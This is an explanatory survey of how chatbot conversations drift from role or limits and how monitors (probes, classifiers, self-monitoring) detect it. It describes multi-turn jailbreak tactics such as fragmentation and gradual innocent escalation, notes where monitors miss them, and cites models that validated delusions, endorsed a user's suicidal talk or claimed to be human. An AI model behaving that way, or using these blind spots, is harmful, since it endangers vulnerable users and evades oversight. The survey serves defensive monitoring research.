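# Monitoring conversational drift during generation: costs, delay and reliability compared with separate classifiers

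## What is conversational drift, and where can a monitor look for it?

Conversational drift is a language model's gradual movement, over many turns, away from the role, subject or limits its deployers intended. (A turn is one user message and the model's reply.) Chatbot operators can look for drift with a monitor, meaning any system that scores a conversation for drift or harm. Drift is hard to detect because most safety filters judge messages one at a time. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) describes them as treating the turns of a dialogue as unrelated.

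An invented conversation shows the difficulty. A retired electrician asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula to average his electricity meter readings by the hour. The assistant provides it and spends the next two turns helping him draw a chart. On turn four he points out a small dip at 3:10 every night, and the assistant suggests a freezer's defrost cycle or a timer on the water heater. He replies that he has ruled those out, and the assistant agrees that the regularity is striking. By turn seven they are converting the dips into letters, which the assistant treats as a puzzle. On turn nine the letters seem to spell the name of the street where he grew up. On turn ten he mentions that his daughter wants him to see a doctor, and the assistant remarks that people who notice things early are often doubted. On turn twelve he asks whether somebody is speaking to him through the grid, and the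 assistant says yes and offers to help him write back.

Any two neighbouring replies in this conversation differ only a little. Turn twelve is alarming beside turn one and unsurprising beside turn eleven.

Drift also occurs in real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Pseudoscientific theories recurred in nine of the logs, and talk of AI sentience recurred in nine. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced similar drift in Qwen 3 32B, an open model. A tester played a user who grew convinced that the model was conscious and whose family had begun to worry. The model hedged at first but later told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

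### Three forms of drift

*Persona drift* is the form of conversational drift in which the model leaves its default assistant character. Developers train a model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but it can take on many other characters. Lu and colleagues use the term for slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of the assistant. These slips can happen without the user intending them.

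A model can also drift by leaving its assigned subject while remaining polite and assistant-like, as when a bank's chatbot gives relationship advice. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) treats staying on subject as a trainable skill called topic-following, in which the model obeys the operator's rules about what to discuss and steers away from other requests. Sometimes the user causes the drift. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, worried that participants would deliberately pull their counselling chatbot away from smoking, and built a monitor to spot them.

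In the remaining form, a user leads the model step by step towards help it should refuse. This is the territory of the multi-turn jailbreak, a strategy for getting past a model's safeguards by spreading a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of what they call conversational risk accumulation. Let g score each turn on its own, between 0 and 1, and let G score a turn in the light of everything before it. Risk has accumulated when

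- the conversation as a whole violates a policy;
- g stays below its alarm level τ on every turn;
- G reaches its own alarm level θ on at least one turn.

A G that returns 1 for every conversation meets the last condition as written, so the definition is useful only if G also does not return 1 for harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues list five ways risk builds up. One is *intent drift*, in which the conversation's goal slowly shifts from benign to harmful. Another is fragmentation, in which the user collects a forbidden procedure as a set of harmless answers. The model may not change at all during fragmentation, in which case a monitor that looks only for changes in the model would miss it.

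*Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) classifies drift differently. It reserves *context drift* for the loss or corruption of relevant information in a conversation, as when a summariser slowly loses the tone the user asked for, and *alignment drift* for departures from intended policies or values. The forms of drift also overlap. The meter conversation departs from both its subject and the assistant persona, and ends in harm although nobody led the model there on purpose.

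That last point limits the evidence, because researchers built most of the monitors in this literature to catch deliberate misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that guard Anthropic's Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is safer to assume that these designs apply to drift than that their error rates do.

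### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It answers a message in two phases. During *prefill* it processes the whole prompt, which includes the operator's instructions, all the earlier turns and the new message. During *decoding* it writes the reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Because prefill ends before decoding begins, a monitor that uses data from prefill can stop a reply before any of it is written.

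Each token passes through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it to the next layer. These vectors, called the model's *activations*, carry information about what the text means and how the model is about to continue it. Some of that information lies along simple directions. One such direction, the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, tracks how close the model is to its default character.

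Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token, which it uses to relate new tokens to earlier ones. The key is roughly like an index entry and the value like the content filed under it. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them at every step. The server can also keep this cache between turns, which is called prefix caching. On turn twelve, it then has to process little more than the new message.

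A KV cache is specific to one model. A second model that monitors the conversation has its own layers, so it must process the text itself, though it can build its own cache as it goes. A monitor that uses the watched model's activations gets its input without extra computation, but only at the moment the model computes them. The cache stores only keys and values, so activations from earlier turns are lost unless they, or a running score based on them, were saved.

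### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors produce a number and compare it with a threshold. Moore and colleagues had a language model read each logged message, along with the three before it, and rate from 0 to 10 how well it matched a description of a behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They set the threshold at 7 for most descriptions, but raised it to 9 for those concerning self-harm or violence to reduce false matches, accepting that they would miss more true ones.

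The *detection rate* is the share of drifting or harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Some papers report the false negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate.

Because drift is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than the people handling them can keep up with. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations drift, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones.

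Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe reply as a false positive if its monitor flags the reply at any point during generation. If each of 50 sentences had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe replies would be flagged. The true figure would be lower because successive checks cover mostly the same text, so their errors tend to coincide. Even so, a threshold that suits one check per reply may be far too low for 50.

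The right threshold for a monitor depends on what its alarm does. Ali and colleagues ran two monitors beside their chatbot for smoking counselling. One checked each reply for possible harm, and they tuned it to flag freely because a false alarm only made the chatbot rewrite the reply. They tuned the off-subject monitor to flag rarely and treat doubtful cases as on-subject, because in a live service its alarm could end the conversation.

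### When a monitor runs and what it is

Two independent design choices remain, one of which is timing. Yu and colleagues describe a monitor's timing within a reply as a schedule, the list of token positions at which it checks the text. For a reply of T tokens, *post-hoc monitoring* has the schedule (T) because it scores the reply once, on completion. *Streaming monitoring* scores a reply while the model is generating it, either at every token, with the schedule (1, 2, …, T), or at fewer points, such as the end of each sentence. A monitor can also run before each reply begins, with the conversation so far and the user's new message as its input.

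The other choice is what does the scoring. A *separate classifier* is a second model that reads the conversation's text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the watched model's activations as input. In *self-monitoring*, the model judges its own text, either in words or by stating a confidence.

A separate classifier can check a reply during generation, because the text arrives token by token, though writers on the subject often assume that it has to be post-hoc. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes most current safety systems as post-hoc and counts the user's exposure to unsafe text before detection as a basic weakness of the design. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that judges finished replies and another that receives each token as the assistant produces it. Cunningham and colleagues run a separate "exchange" classifier on batches of tokens during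 generation, whose input includes the user's side of the conversation. SentGuard holds text in a buffer and checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user sees only text that has passed.

Post-hoc monitoring can take place before the user reads the reply. The harm monitor of Ali and colleagues checked each finished reply before the chatbot released it, which made the user wait.

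Separate classifiers can also work between turns. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) presents an external monitor that tracks the conversation and advises the assistant at every turn. Its advice ranges from no intervention to an explicit refusal.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability: p = σ(w · h + b), where w is the vector of weights and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues apply probes to the activations of the user's prompt, so the score is ready before the answer begins. Li and colleagues attach a somewhat larger network that scores every token during decoding and keeps a compact memory of the evidence so far. However, using a probe does not guarantee an early score. Lu and colleagues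 average activations over a finished turn before they measure persona drift, and Li and colleagues note that researchers had tested earlier "streaming" probes on finished text that the monitored model had not written.

A model can also monitor itself at all three timings. After replying, it can report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces training for such reports. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model answers and is then asked how well it complied, and training rewards this second output only for honesty. Before replying, the model can review the conversation. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list signs of manipulation, weigh an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one, and give a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether the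 model answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

A model can retract text while it is still generating a reply. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model emits a special token that rejects everything written so far, then starts again. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a token that states how many of the preceding tokens to delete. Software outside the model removes those tokens from what the user sees, but the model's KV cache is unchanged, so they remain in the context for what follows.

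| | Separate classifier | Probe | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reply | Moore and colleagues: ratings of logged messages | Lu and colleagues: average over a finished turn | OpenAI: confession |
| At each turn, before the reply | *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*: advice to the assistant | Kramár and colleagues: score of the prompt | Miah and colleagues: stated risk score |
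| During generation | Yu and colleagues: check of each sentence | Li and colleagues: score for each token | Sel and colleagues: retraction of recent tokens |

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already produces. *Activation Monitoring* also argues that text classifiers slow a service down and break easily under deliberate attack. A probe might also detect a change of character before it shows in the wording. But a probe works for only one model, the operator needs access to that model's internals, and a long, strange conversation may produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

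A separate classifier works with any model, including one whose internals the operator cannot see, and it does not change when the monitored model does. However, it has to process the whole conversation again, and the same persuasive text can also influence its output.

Self-monitoring needs no second system and can give reasons that a person can check. The meter conversation shows its weakness, because the model judging turn eleven would also have written the ten replies before it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) finds that models are more lenient in this arrangement than when they judge the same material in a fresh context, though it tested coding and computer tasks rather than drifting conversations.

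Yu and colleagues argue for checking each sentence, because a check on the whole reply comes too late and a single token means too little. They are concerned with harmful content, where one reply can do all the damage. A monitor usually has more time to catch drift. A check between turns, at turn seven or ten, could have interrupted the electrician's conversation early enough. Token-by-token scoring would have helped most on turn twelve, when the assistant was about to tell him yes.

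## How do conversations drift, and how quickly?

Operators usually set a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, and assume the model will follow it to the end. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two models that are now old, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

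Researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." In every round, the researchers copied the conversation, replaced the latest message with a fixed test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and scored the answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program returned the probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 such system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

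LLaMA-2-70B followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds of conversation. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it was never given and could only have picked up from the way the partner wrote. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost 10% of its score.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, causes drift. The weights for each new token add up to 1, so the system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. In one part of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, this share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 100-token prompt getting 10% after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. The researchers argue, from a simplified mathematical model,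 that a language model's own words stay close to what the system prompt set up, while the other party's words bring in new material that reduces the prompt's share of attention.

The evidence that fading attention causes drift is weak. The researchers measured drift in one model and attention in another, and they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. When they changed the attention calculation to give the system prompt more weight, the model followed the prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. However, the extra weight might help the model follow the prompt even if something else caused the drift, and repeating the prompt during the conversation could work about as well.

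Newer models still have the problem. *One Battle After Another* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following over many turns, ranks GPT-5 first with a stability score of only 66.40%. It also reports that differences between models become clearer as conversations get longer. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.

These results are averages, and an average can fall smoothly even if every conversation fails suddenly, as long as they fail at different points. *From Drift to Snap*, a student's exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, tested Llama 3.1 70B in 26 long dialogues and looked at each one individually. In 14 of them the model had an instruction never to use contractions, and in the other 12 it had safety instructions that the user's prompts attacked. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those it complied for some time and then failed abruptly, most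 often around turn 10.

Testing with a rule against contractions probably exaggerates drift, because a single "don't" breaks the rule. The author also tried to predict failure from activations at turn 5 and was right 71.4% of the time, which matches 10 of the 14 contraction dialogues. Nine of the 14 ended in failure, so always predicting failure would have been almost as accurate.

### The Assistant Axis

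Checking whether a model is still behaving like an assistant is harder to automate than checking whether a reply is in French. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and built an axis for each.

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and had another model write five system prompts for each.
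2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. A judge model labelled each response as fully, somewhat or not at all in the role, and the researchers discarded those that were not.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses, keeping full and partial role-play apart. Each role now had a vector.
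5. They did the same with 1,200 responses in which the model answered the questions as itself. This gave the default assistant vector, a.
6. They averaged the fully role-playing vectors to get r, and subtracted it from a.

The result, v = a − r, is the Assistant Axis. To find where a reply lies on it, they average the reply's activations into one vector h and compute the projection:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

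Here h · v is the same multiply-and-sum as in a simple probe, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A high score means the reply is close to the default assistant.

This example uses activation vectors with two numbers, although real ones have thousands. Let a = (5, 1) and r = (1, −2). Then v = (4, 3), which has length 5. The default assistant scores (5 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 4.6, and the average role scores −0.4. An early reply with h = (3, 1) scores 3.0, and a later one with h = (2, −1) scores 1.0, so the model has moved towards role-play. A reply with h = (0, 5) would also score 3.0, despite having very different activations from (3, 1), because movement perpendicular to the axis doesn't change the score.

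There is good evidence that the axis captures something real. Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using information about which one was the assistant's. This direction was similar to the axis in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The consultant and evaluator roles lay near the assistant's end, and the ghost and bard roles lay near the other. Changing a model's position on the axis also changed its behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant's end, it claimed a human birthplace and years of work experience. When they pushed models towards that end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that assigned them a villainous role.

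The axis still captures only a small part of the variation in the model's activations. Even all the directions that distinguish roles, taken together, explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of that variation during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the replies.

### Which conversations move the model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations with three other models. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each on coding, and the same number on writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. In coding and writing, all three tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy, they drifted well away from it. The pattern was the same whichever model played the user.

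The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message alone predicts a model's position. They converted each message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and fitted a regression. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the reply that followed, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The second figure is lower at least partly because the change also depends on the model's previous position, which the previous message had largely determined and which the regression did not include.

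Models therefore seem to drift largely because users' messages drift. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it. The conversation history still matters, because users write each message in response to what the model has already said. The electrician with the electricity meter, for example, would not have asked in his first message whether somebody was speaking to him through the grid.

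A model can also return to the assistant's range after drifting. In one test, the user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score dropped immediately. Later the user asked ordinary practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the score rose back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information before this, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts.

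A low score is a weak predictor of harm. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an innocent question, then asked harmful questions on the second turn. The correlation between the first-turn score and the rate of harmful answers on the second turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, also reports that only some of the distant characters comply with harmful requests at substantial rates. Models near the assistant end rarely complied, so a high score is fairly reassuring. A low score is a reason to look more closely at the conversation.

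All of these results are limited because the users were simulated and the three models were neither frontier models nor trained to reason at length before answering.

### Does coding really keep a model stable?

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, nearly all on software projects. An agent takes many steps per turn, such as opening a file or running a test. The session they used to compare 23 models had 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps.

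Their method resembles the one from 2024. They copy the session at some point, tell the model to set the coding aside, ask it an unrelated question, and discard the copy so that the session itself is undisturbed. The main questions concern the model as a programmer, for example its favourite programming language. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers repeat the question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure, and define the drift gap as

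Δ = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session).

A positive gap means the real session made the model less like an assistant. For example, a model might say it has no preferences after filler, but choose Python and praise it after the real session.

The gaps, averaged over 12 points in the session, ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6 reached +1.00, but the researchers tested it at only one point. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Neither the developer nor training in reasoning predicted it well. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a gap of −0.05. In tests from September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

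The gaps also appeared early. Ding and colleagues examined the start of the session more closely for four Claude models, with margins of error of up to about half a point:

| Drift gap at agent step | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.68 | +0.44 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +1.08 |
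| Opus 4.1 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | +0.12 |

This session averaged about eight steps per turn, so step 25 falls within the first four turns. The researchers tested all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 and found that the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. The agent replaced older parts of the session with a summary 169 times, but this did not reset the gap.

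The two studies measured different things, so their findings on whether coding keeps a model stable may not conflict. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions, and their results suggest that a coding question pulls a model towards the assistant. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. A model could plausibly stay assistant-like through hours of debugging and still be less guarded about its tastes than in a fresh chat. Plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no such gap in 21 of the 22 models tested with them.

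Two models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of −0.03, which fits the earlier finding that it stays stable during coding. Qwen 3 32B had a gap of +0.469 and drifted in all 57 sessions. To compare the measures directly, Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back along the Assistant Axis until the projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. They tried this at only one layer, but a monitor that tracks the projection could miss the change in manner that the judge detects.

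The measured gap also depends on the judge. With Sonnet 5 across all the sessions, the average gap was +0.165 under the main judge, but the averages from five judges from different developers ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so even its direction was uncertain. The ranking of models was more consistent across judges, so Ding and colleagues rely on it more than on the size of the gap. They also used measures that need no judge, such as response length. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven times as much after the real session as after filler.

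All 23 models received the same session, which a Claude model had produced. Part of the gap may therefore come from imitating another model's style. Nobody has measured how far each model drifts in its own sessions.

### Where drift leads

Models influence each other as they talk. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each reply by an embedding of its text and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly style and behaviour. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart. The same pattern appeared when neither side had a position to defend.

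Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states into which a physical system settles. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual end point. If model A ends at s_A when it debates itself, B ends at s_B, and A ends at m when it debates B, then A's pull towards B is

α = ((m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A)) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's end point, and 1 means it reached it. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often. However, the models also moved off the line between the two end points, by an average of 0.73 to 0.89 times the distance between them, so a partner's influence explains only part of where they went.

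Ko and Geiping summarise Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tone.

If a model's conversations tend to reach the same end state, an operator could find it before deployment by letting the model talk to itself, and then build a monitor to detect it. The same end states may not occur with human users, because people get bored, change the subject and end the conversation.

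### Drift that somebody wanted

A model can leave its default character because somebody asked it to. The axis depends on this, since the researchers built it from roles they had assigned. They also found that requests to write in a particular author's voice lower the score. In a role-playing game, a low score may mean that the model is playing its role as asked, and a sudden return to the assistant's manner would be the failure.

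The projection measures only persona drift, so it could also miss other kinds of drift, such as the bank's chatbot giving relationship advice. A user who gathers a forbidden procedure through how-to questions might even raise the score, because such questions keep models near the assistant end.

Assistant projections also vary by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports projections of 47.01 for languages with plentiful training text, 37.04 for a middle group and 20.31 for languages with little. An alarm that triggers below 30 might therefore suit the first group but flag typical replies in the last. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis between assistant and role-play, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant persona.

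An operator who uses such a score therefore needs a baseline measured in the intended role and in the language of the conversation. A drop from that baseline is better evidence of unwanted drift than a low score alone.

### The harmful step

The slow declines and the sudden failures may be part of the same process. A model's internal position can shift a little on every turn while its replies remain acceptable, until it gives an unacceptable one. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which a simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model was cautious at first, and its score declined slowly over many turns. Near the end, the user spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea in a single reply.

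A monitor that kept the scores of previous turns could have detected that decline several turns earlier. In this form, the projection is an average over the finished reply, so stopping the last reply would have required a score computed before or during generation. The regression on user messages gives some support for scoring before the reply, since it predicted much of the next reply's position without using any of its text.

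Even a token-by-token monitor would have little to detect in some harmful replies. In another of these conversations, a user who was withdrawing from everyone told Qwen that they would never talk to anyone else again. Qwen promised to stay with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Each sentence sounded kind, and the reply was dangerous mainly because of what the user had said and what the model had left out.

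## How can a monitor follow drift from turn to turn?

The risk accumulation that Mishra and colleagues define does not show in any single turn, so a monitor has to combine information from several. The obvious method is to score each turn and average the scores. This fails because an average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives the case of a user whose four messages each score 0.5, with the alarm set at 0.7. Whatever weights w₁ to w₄ the monitor gives the messages, the average is

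(0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ + 0.5w₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) = 0.5.

Forty such messages would also average 0.5, although persistence ought to increase suspicion.

Corll instead takes the highest score in the conversation and adds 0.45 times the share of the user's messages that scored above zero. Signs such as steadily rising scores add more. The four messages now score 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, which triggers the alarm. If only one of four messages scores above zero, at 0.3, the conversation scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41, which is too low to trigger it. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.20%.

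The scores came from searches for suspicious phrases, and Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences of the kind those searches are meant to find. The method caught none of a separate set of attacks that escalated gradually in innocent language, since no formula for combining scores can help when every message scores zero.

Judging single turns more accurately would only partly help a monitor follow drift, because the meaning of a turn depends on what came before it. For example, turning dips in a meter reading into letters is a harmless puzzle for most people, but it looks more like drift once the user has ruled out every ordinary explanation for the dips.

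Some evidence supports single-turn scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange in mental-health conversations separately, the average closely tracked its score for the whole conversation. But the researchers acknowledge that separate scores cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange. An operator also can't tell from an accurate final average when the trouble began.

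To catch gradual drift early, a monitor needs an input that changes before any turn looks harmful, and a way to carry that input from one turn to the next.

### The path through activation space

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, uses activations as that input. Each time the user sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far, and a probe takes the activation vector of the last token at one middle-to-late layer. This happens before the reply begins. Over a conversation the vectors v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on form a path, which Kulkarni describes with five trajectory features. At turn t they are:

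- drift magnitude, the length of the latest step: ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖;
- cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the last two vectors: (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖);
- cumulative drift, the total length of all steps so far;
- drift acceleration, the length of the latest step minus the length of the one before;
- mean drift, the cumulative drift divided by t − 1.

The first turn has no step before it, so its features are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 by convention.

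Suppose a four-turn conversation produces the two-dimensional vectors (6, 0), (6, 1), (3, 5) and (6, 1). The step from the second to the third is (−3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity of those two vectors is (6 × 3 + 1 × 5) / (√37 × √34) ≈ 0.65. The full set is:

| Turn | Vector | Drift magnitude | Cosine similarity | Cumulative drift | Drift acceleration | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
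| 1 | (6, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (6, 1) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 5) | 5 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | (6, 1) | 5 | 0.65 | 11 | 0 | 3.67 |

By turn four, the conversation is back where it was at turn two, 1 unit from its starting point. Its cumulative drift is still 11, because cumulative drift measures the length of the path, which can't shrink. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues instead measures position along a chosen direction, so it can show that the conversation has returned.

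These features ignore direction because it varied from attack to attack, while the total path was consistently long. Kulkarni suggests the path is long because an attacker has to move the conversation through several phases, such as building trust, steering and finally asking for something harmful, and each change of phase moves the activations. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness".

A harmless conversation that jumps from recipes to tax to holiday plans should also produce a long path. Consistent with this, a classifier given only the five features caught 87–93% of attacks but flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations. Kulkarni's main probe therefore also takes the full activation vector, which has more than 5,000 numbers. The probe consists of 300 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Together, the trees produce a probability that the turn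 is part of an attack, and the probe flags the conversation if this probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

### How well the path predicts an attack

Kulkarni first trained the probe on 1,125 conversations written by a language model and tested it on 797 more. The harmless conversations covered some of the same subjects as the attacks, such as computer security, so that the probe could not identify attacks by subject alone. With only the current activation vector, a probe on Gemma 3 27B caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

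For a broader test, Kulkarni expanded both the training and test data with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and SafeDialBench, a benchmark of attack dialogues. The best probe, on Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 89.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.4%.

That detection rate is weak evidence about real users, because only 166 of the 963 attacks in the test came from LMSYS. On the LMSYS conversations alone, detection was 47–71%, and it was lower still in the longest ones. The false positive rate may also be an underestimate. Kulkarni's separate figures for this model are 2.0% of 200 synthetic conversations and 5.4% of 634 from LMSYS, or about 4.6% if combined.

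The LMSYS labels come from an OpenAI moderation filter that flagged individual messages, so a gradual attack would count as harmless if the filter flagged none of its messages. The real-world figures therefore measure how well the probe agrees with a single-turn filter.

The probe also depends heavily on its training data. When Kulkarni trained it only on synthetic conversations, it flagged 99.1% of harmless LMSYS conversations. It caught none of the attacks in SafeDialBench when that benchmark was left out of the training data.

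Every turn in the synthetic data is labelled as benign, pivoting (steering towards a harmful request without making one) or adversarial. With these labels, the false positive rate on synthetic data was 0.5–2%, compared with 50–59% when each whole conversation had a single label. A likely reason is that a conversation-level label marks the innocent opening of an attack as adversarial, so the probe learns to flag innocent openings. TurnGate, the text-based monitor in *One Turn Too Late*, also relies on turn-level labels, which mark the earliest turn at which the assistant's reply would give the user enough to do harm.

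Kulkarni found that probes did not transfer usefully between models. The test used only the five features, because activation vectors from different models are not comparable. Kulkarni measured F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The probes had an F1 of 62.7–73.1% on the model that supplied the training data and averaged 50.4% on the others, which Kulkarni describes as near random. An operator who changes models would have to collect activations and train a new probe, although training takes less than a minute.

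The strongest result concerns early warning. Kulkarni generated 329 attacks with a long build-up, averaging 6.7 pivoting turns instead of the original 1.9. Probes on the four models flagged 66–83% of these attacks before the first harmful turn, compared with 22–26% of the original attacks. On average, the alarm came 1.2–1.6 turns before the first harmful turn, up from 0.1–0.3. Each message counts as a turn in Kulkarni's sample conversations, so this lead may be less than one full exchange between user and assistant. Ordinary drift would presumably build up slowly too, but these conversations were attacks written by a language model.

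### A running memory of the text

A separate classifier can also follow a conversation. DeepContext, a monitor from the security company Highflame, needs no access to the watched model and tracks only the user's messages. It handles each new message in three steps:

1. A small language model converts the message into an embedding e, giving more weight to words that matter for safety.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, combines e with its memory of the earlier messages, h.
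3. A classifier takes both the updated memory and e, and gives a probability that the user is attempting an attack.

The classifier receives e directly so that one blatant message can trigger the alarm at once.

The recurrent network is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It updates each number in its memory by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ,

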